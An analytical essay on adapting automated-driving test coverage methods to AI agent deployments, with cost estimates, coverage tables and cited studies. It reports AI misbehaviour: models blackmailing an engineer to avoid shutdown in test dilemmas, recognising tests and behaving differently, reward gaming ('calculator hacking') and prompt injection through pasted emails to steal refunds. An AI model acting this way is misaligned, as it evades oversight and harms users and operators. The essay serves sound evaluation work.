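Multiplying the numbers of values gives 518,400 configurations. A suite that covers every pair of values can be far smaller. It needs at least 240 configurations, because the 20 kinds of prompt and 12 sets of tools form 240 pairs, and the same configurations can probably cover the other 1,085 pairs. Covering every triple takes at least 2,400 configurations.

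A single run of each configuration is weak evidence, because a language model can respond differently to the same input. By the "three times" rule, the developer needs about 3,000 runs without a failure to show with 95% confidence that one configuration fails less than once in 1,000 runs. These runs can be cheap. Cartagena and Teixeira paid about $120 for the 17,496 runs of their tool-use experiment, or 0.7 cents each, and at that price the totals are:

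| Suite | Configurations | Runs | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every pair | 240 | 720,000 | $5,000 |
| Every triple | 2,400 | 7.2 million | $49,000 |
| Every combination of four | 14,400 | 43 million | $300,000 |
| All configurations | 518,400 | 1.6 billion | $10.7 million |

A large AI company could afford even the tests in the last row, and the runs use the real model, whereas a carmaker's simulator only approximates a camera in the rain. But Cartagena and Teixeira's runs were short, averaging one to three calls to the model. If each run takes an agent an hour and costs $1, testing every pair costs $720,000 and testing everything costs $1.6 billion.

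If every configuration fails once in 10,000 runs, a tenth of the permitted rate, about 62 of the 240 will still have at least one failure in their 3,000 runs. The developer therefore has to decide beforehand how many failures to permit. The 95% confidence applies to each configuration separately, so for all 240 limits to hold together with 95% confidence, each configuration needs about 8,500 runs without a failure.

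Sampling from real usage takes far fewer runs. If the developer draws 3,000 sessions at random from its traffic and sees no failures, the overall failure rate is below 1 in 1,000 at 95% confidence, however many configurations there are. This is useful to the developer, which is responsible for all the traffic. But an operator with a thousandth of the traffic will contribute only about three of those sessions, so the result is nearly useless to that operator.

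### The domain statement and the catalogue

The domain statement needs less adaptation than any other tool from automated driving, since operators can enforce much of it in software. Carmakers still lack a measure of how far an ODD covers the conditions a vehicle actually meets, which De Gelder and colleagues leave to future research. An AI operator can use the domain statement to measure this directly. If 9,940 of yesterday's 10,000 sessions met every condition in the statement that software can check, the figure is 99.4%, and the operator can read the other 60 sessions.

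The main change is that the statement needs a new version number and a new approval whenever an operator edits the prompt. Operators may do that daily, whereas a motorway changes slowly. The factors are also harder to guess. Anthropic researchers tested an older model, Claude Sonnet 4, in a fictional story that gave it an opportunity to sabotage research. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model behaved much better when the story called the AI "Claude" than when it used other, randomly chosen names. Many operators rename their assistants, but the assistant's name is not among the seven factors, and few people would have thought to include it.

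The catalogue of situations transfers less well. PEGASUS could make its list of two-vehicle motorway collisions complete because geometry limits how two vehicles can collide, but nothing comparable limits text. Kutasov and colleagues say that they cannot enumerate every scenario in which Claude might misbehave.

*Who Tests the Testers?* (2026) measured how much existing safety benchmarks for tool-using agents leave out. The researchers derived rules from a benchmark's known cases, had a program generate new unsafe interactions, and counted those that the rules failed to catch. As they raised the number of generated cases from 10 to 100, the program found a broader range of unsafe behaviour, but with diminishing gains. The paper describes absolute completeness as unattainable in practice. The diminishing gains are also weaker evidence of coverage than a flattening curve for recorded traffic,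 because they may reflect only the limits of what the program could generate.

The developer can close part of the list by classifying harmful actions instead of the inputs that lead to them. This is an inference by analogy with the challenger framework, which covers a mattress on the road without naming it. If the airline's assistant can only view bookings, change them and issue refunds, anything it does outside the conversation has to go through one of those three tools, whatever a customer types. Cartagena and Teixeira showed that this is workable by scoring forbidden tool calls with fixed rules, so no human or model had to judge whether an action was forbidden. But the approach doesn't cover harmful words. It also helps little when a tool is as general as a web browser or a command line, because the possible actions are then as open-ended as the text.

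### Tags and combinations

Tag-based coverage works for AI sessions without any change to the formula. Suppose the developer samples test sessions of the airline's assistant and counts them by type of request and by three tags:

| | Booking change | Refund | Baggage question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation in Spanish | 22 | 4 | 35 |
| Memory switched on | 31 | 12 | 18 |
| Text pasted by the customer | 7 | 0 | 10 |

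If each cell requires ten examples, the table's coverage is 71 out of 90, or 79%. The empty cell matters most, because a pasted email with hidden instructions is a plausible way to steal a refund. A tester can write ten sessions containing such emails in an afternoon and run them on the real model, which raises coverage to 90%.

The weaknesses also carry over. Deleting the tag for pasted text would raise the original score from 79% to 90% without any new tests. Averaging several scores can also hide a gap. *AgentAssay* (2026), a proposed method for testing AI agents, measures coverage in five dimensions, including the share of the intended language models on which developers have tested the agent. The overall score is the geometric mean of the five, so a zero in any dimension makes the total zero, but smaller gaps have less effect. An agent tested on one of four intended models, with 100%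 in the other dimensions, still scores 76%.

Testers can reuse existing software to cover combinations of values. *Pimp My LLM* (2026) used two standard pairwise coverage algorithms to choose among a language model's inference settings, which control how it runs, and included random selection for comparison. How many factors it takes to cause a failure remains an open question. Kuhn and colleagues answered it for conventional software using hundreds of error reports, but there seems to be no comparable collection for AI configurations.

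Testing every pair of values is evidently not always enough. In half of Cartagena and Teixeira's prompts, the user named the tool to use, and in the rest described only the goal. For GPT-5.2, naming the tool raised the rate of forbidden calls by 21 to 29 percentage points in pharmaceuticals, finance and infrastructure, but lowered it by 19 points in employment. None of the other five models showed a significant overall effect. The result depends on the model, the wording and the field together. A suite can contain every pair of these values and still never combine GPT-5.2 with a named tool and a pharmaceutical database.

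In this example, the combination makes a failure more likely but not certain, so the method also needs repeated runs of each configuration. Suppose two settings together produce a failure in 20% of runs. One run of a configuration that contains both will probably miss the failure, while 14 runs have a 96% chance of revealing it. Fourteen runs of each of the 240 configurations come to 3,360 runs, which would have cost about $23 at the price above. Pairwise testing is therefore a very cheap way to look for large effects, though not for failures that occur once in 1,000 runs.

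The ordinary software around the model, called the harness, also needs coverage. It passes the model's output to tools and decides what happens next, for instance whether to end a session after three blocked calls. *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests* (2026) examined the points in existing agents where the program's path depends on the model's output. Of the 98 that control the agent's sequence of steps, the developers' tests fully covered only 14 and left 62 uncovered. Coverage was also low where the decision depended on text the model had generated or on earlier events in the run. Testers could close this gap because the number of branches is finite, unlike the number of possible conversations.

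### When a pass does not carry over

A suite of 240 configurations supports a claim about all 518,400 only if the untested ones behave like their tested neighbours. Physics provides some reason to expect this of a braking car, but the evidence for a language model has to come from experiments.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. On single tries, the top five models answered 96% to 98% correctly. When a model had to be right consistently across repeated tries and all four variants, the same five averaged 86%, although they could solve every family at least once.

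Part of this drop is arithmetic, since a model that errs at random 3% of the time gives four correct answers in a row only 89% of the time. The researchers also chose questions that at least one model had got wrong, so the figures don't show how often models err in normal use. Of the wrong answers, 73% involved visual perception, which matters more for an assistant that reads photographs of damaged luggage than for one that handles only text. Even so, in about one family in seven, a model that answered a question correctly once also got that question or a near-copy wrong, and entire configurations differ far more than these near-copies do.

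Testing a car on a track may reveal little about how it behaves in traffic. Testing a language model has a further problem that cars do not normally pose, because the model may recognise the test and behave differently. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues) found that OpenAI's models showed signs of suspecting a test much more often in traditional evaluations than in real use.

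If a model recognises nine tests in ten as tests and behaves perfectly in those, only 300 of the 3,000 clean runs count as evidence, and the failure rate they rule out rises from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. More runs of the same kind help only if the model fails to recognise some of them. Combinatorial suites may be especially easy to recognise, because they contain odd mixtures such as a tutoring prompt with payment tools and airline baggage rules. No experiment has shown this, but it suggests a conflict between covering every combination and keeping the tests realistic.

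Training can also stop tests from predicting real behaviour. Kutasov and colleagues tested models on fictional dilemmas in which a model could, for example, blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. The models were trained before Anthropic published these tests, so the tests could not have been in their training data. Kutasov and colleagues then trained one model on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the assistant resists temptation, and its rate of misbehaviour in the tests fell from 22% to 15%. Training on better-reasoned answers reduced the rate to about 3%, and adding more of this data reduced it to about 1%.

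The training did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits, though a developer that looked only at these tests would have considered the problem nearly solved. Kutasov and colleagues warn that this kind of training makes misbehaviour harder to detect without reducing it much. Training on a much smaller set of conversations, in which the assistant advises a user facing an ethical dilemma, improved the test results just as much and led to better results in a separate assessment.

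A developer should therefore train and test on separate configurations. A second suite of 240 built from the same seven factors would probably not be enough, since the training dilemmas in the experiment were also similar but not identical to the tests. The test configurations have to differ in kind, perhaps by varying factors that the training suite did not vary.

The catalogue is still useful in training as a source of variety. Almost all the environments Anthropic had used to train Claude 4 to avoid harm were plain conversations without tools. When the researchers varied the system prompts and added descriptions of tools the model didn't need, misbehaviour in the dilemmas fell substantially. This result supports training across many configurations, but it doesn't justify treating good results on them as proof.

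### What usage logs can and can't reveal

AI companies' greatest advantage over carmakers is their enormous records of real use. A developer needs about 3 million logged sessions to have a 95% chance of finding at least one example of a configuration type that occurs in one session in a million. A service with 10 million sessions a day collects that many in just over seven hours.

The logs can also be used to estimate the missing mass, which is the share of sessions whose type of configuration has not yet been seen. If 1,200 types appear exactly once among the 3 million sessions, the Good–Turing estimate of this share is 0.04%, or about 4,000 sessions a day. This estimate is more informative than the count of 518,400 possible combinations, most of which may never be used.

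The estimate requires independent samples, but sessions are not independent. One operator's overnight job can produce 50,000 sessions with the same unusual configuration, making it look common. Counting operators instead of sessions avoids this but greatly reduces the sample. A developer with 100,000 operators can expect to have seen only those configuration types that at least one operator in about 33,000 uses. The probabilities also change over time. A tool released tomorrow does not appear in today's logs, so any estimate of the missing mass soon goes out of date.

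Williams and colleagues directly tested whether usage logs can be used to forecast a new model's misbehaviour. They removed the old model's last reply from real ChatGPT conversations and had the new model write a replacement. Automated graders checked the new replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and after the new model's release the researchers compared the forecasts with its actual behaviour. They used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. Because the conversations come from real use, the researchers think coverage depends largely on sample size and on how well the graders detect misbehaviour.

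Among behaviours whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the method correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of the 13 cases where a comparison was possible. A set of difficult prompts, chosen because earlier models had failed on them, gave the correct direction in only 7 of 13. Hauer and colleagues had seen the reason in cars. A recorded lane change may catch one version of the software driving too close to other vehicles, but the next version may keep a larger distance and never change lanes, so the old recording no longer tests anything.

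Overall, however, the method did no better than assuming that every rate would stay the same, since many rates hardly changed. Its worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", a way of gaming the training reward that first appeared in GPT-5.1. The method predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.4, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Most of the largest errors arose because the simulation did not accurately reproduce the real environment, including the state of the tools. If it had reproduced the environment perfectly, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

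A bigger limitation for coverage is that the study left out Codex (OpenAI's coding agent), ChatGPT Enterprise, conversations with attached files, and all traffic through the API, which other businesses use to build on the models. In ordinary ChatGPT, OpenAI is in effect the operator. The results are therefore good evidence about the variety in what users type, but hardly any evidence about the variety in the prompts and tools that operators choose, which the seven factors describe.

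Outsiders have difficulty checking such work because they generally have no access to private conversations, a limit OpenAI acknowledges. Williams and colleagues found that public collections of chats give weaker but still useful forecasts. An independent assessor could use these collections to check a developer's figures for ordinary chat, but would need the operators' cooperation to check figures for business configurations.

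Exposure weighting uses the same logs. Suppose 2% of sessions involve payment tools and one in 500 of these fails, while one in 50,000 of the rest fails. The overall failure rate is then about one in 17,000, and two thirds of all failures come from the payment sessions. A developer could learn this by concentrating its tests on payment sessions and then weighting the results by their share of traffic, as with dangerous cut-ins.

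This calculation fails when someone deliberately chooses inputs that cause failures. Other drivers rarely search for a car's weak point, but a thief who discovers that an attack through pasted emails works on refund requests in Spanish can automate it overnight. A case that made up one session in a million last month may make up one in a thousand today, which increases its contribution to the failure rate a thousandfold. For attacks, a developer should estimate how hard it is to find a successful input and how much damage one can do, because past frequency measures neither.

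### Targets and monitoring

Khlaaf's objection applies to every failure rate in this example. Engineers developed reliability figures for hardware parts that wear out or break at random. Software failures are systematic, because a flaw in the design produces the same failure whenever the same conditions arise. In her view, treating them as random is technically infeasible and doesn't help engineers find the flaw.

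The second half of this argument is convincing, since a failure rate of one in 1,000 doesn't identify what an engineer should repair. The first half applies less to tests drawn from real usage. Even if a model always fails on a certain request, customers send that request with some frequency, which a random sample of sessions can estimate. The estimate is valid only for the population the sessions came from, so it becomes unreliable if the operator changes or an attacker starts using the system.

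Setting the target is harder than testing against it. The EU regulation suggests a target in deaths per hour for driverless vehicles. A general AI model can give a wrong refund, reveal a customer's illness or delete a database, and these harms have no common unit. The airline could compare its assistant's error rate with that of its own staff, which resembles the positive risk balance in ISO 21448. But the model's developer has no single profession to compare the model with.

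The tests also need a reliable way to recognise failure. A collision is obvious, but Williams and colleagues had to rely on another model to label each reply. If such a grader raises a false alarm once in 1,000 runs, even a perfect assistant has only a 5% chance of completing 3,000 runs without a recorded failure. If the grader misses half of the real failures, the developer needs twice as many runs to support the same claim. Fixed rules for forbidden tool calls avoid much of this uncertainty, but they cover only actions that someone can define in advance. In Cartagena and Teixeira's experiment, such rules flagged 3.8% of sessions with legitimate requests overall and 14.2% of DeepSeek's, though some of the flagged calls did go beyond what the task required.

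Safety performance indicators (SPIs) transfer well. OpenAI describes repeating the same measurements on live traffic after release to check its forecasts. Adding a threshold to such a measurement makes it an SPI as UL 4600 defines it. For example, if the limit were 5 cases of calculator hacking per 100,000 replies, the real rate of 35.2 would have been seven times the limit, and any large service would have detected this within a day. The airline could monitor blocked tool calls, refunds that staff later reverse, and the share of sessions outside its domain statement. It can switch off a tool as soon as an indicator crosses its threshold, which is faster than recalling a car.

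As with cars, this method misses rare harms that have no warning signs. With AI, responsibility is also divided. The developer would see a new kind of misbehaviour most clearly by comparing sessions across thousands of operators, but it may not be allowed to read them, and each operator sees only its own. An indicator for the whole model therefore depends on an agreement about who reports what to whom.

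### Coverage in published system cards

AI developers publish much of their safety evidence in system cards, reports that accompany a new model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes them as two configurations of one model with different levels of safeguards. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) presents the November release the same way. "Configuration" here refers to the filters against dangerous uses in fields such as biology and cybersecurity, not to the prompts, tools and memory that an operator adds.

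Anthropic reported a low level of misaligned behaviour in the earlier Mythos 5 and inferred that Fable 5's would be similar because both configurations use the same underlying model. This inference is reasonable where the only difference is an added filter. It would be much riskier for operators' configurations, because a few sentences in a prompt greatly changed the behaviour of the models that Cartagena and Teixeira tested.

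The cards organise their evidence mainly by type of danger. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews the latest card section by section, including those on biological threats, cyber capabilities, agentic safety and prompt injection (instructions hidden in material the model reads). The airline would benefit from knowing how well a model resists prompt injection, but it would also need to know whether the tests included refund tools, stored memories and Spanish.

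The most relevant figures come from Anthropic's alignment assessment of Claude Mythos Preview. According to *Section 4a*, a third-party summary of the model's system card, the broadest behavioural test consisted of 2,300 sessions across about 1,150 scenarios, some with real computer tools in an isolated environment. Like kilometres driven, these counts don't measure coverage. If the scenarios had been arranged around the seven factors, 1,150 would have been enough to cover every pair of factor values but not every triple. With two sessions per scenario, a failure that occurs in 20% of runs of one scenario would go unnoticed 64% of the time.

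Developers do not seem to publish a coverage percentage for deployment configurations. The closest equivalent is a threshold in the study by Williams and colleagues, who recorded the hypothesis, before analysing the results, that no new kind of misaligned behaviour would occur in ChatGPT traffic at a rate of about 0.003% or more. Ruling out one such behaviour at that rate takes about 100,000 sampled replies, if the graders would recognise it. Hauer and colleagues make the same kind of claim for road traffic. Such a claim is more informative than a count of scenarios because it specifies a population and a smallest detectable rate.

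The latest card's update on alignment risk is the part that most resembles a safety case. Mowshowitz calls it a "delta" in his heading, meaning a change from an earlier assessment. Arguing from changes avoids repeating the whole case for each model, but the conclusion then depends on showing that nothing else relevant has changed. If operators have since given the model more powerful tools, the old assessment may no longer apply, even if the model itself is identical.

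### Verdicts

These verdicts are judgements based on the evidence above, not findings of any standard or study:

| Tool | Verdict for AI configurations | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Domain statement | Transfers well for a single deployment | Software can enforce prompts, tools and limits and count the exceptions; requests remain hard to classify |
| Catalogue of situations | Useful, but never complete | No geometry limits what people can type; only a short list of tools can close part of it |
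| Tag-based coverage | Transfers unchanged, including its weaknesses | Testers can fill gaps cheaply; the score still depends on the chosen tags |
| t-way coverage | Good for finding large effects, with repeated runs | Combinations change failure rates, and nobody knows how many factors matter |
| Unseen-type estimates | Work for past usage, for a short time | Logs are huge, but sessions are not independent and operators keep inventing new configurations |
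| Exposure weighting | Works for accidents, fails for attacks | Attackers choose the rare cases |
| Validation targets | The calculation transfers; the guarantee is weaker | Runs are cheap, but models may recognise tests, graders make mistakes and there is no agreed level of acceptable harm |
| SPIs | Transfer well where someone can see the traffic | Developers can repeat their measurements after release, but business sessions may be out of their view |
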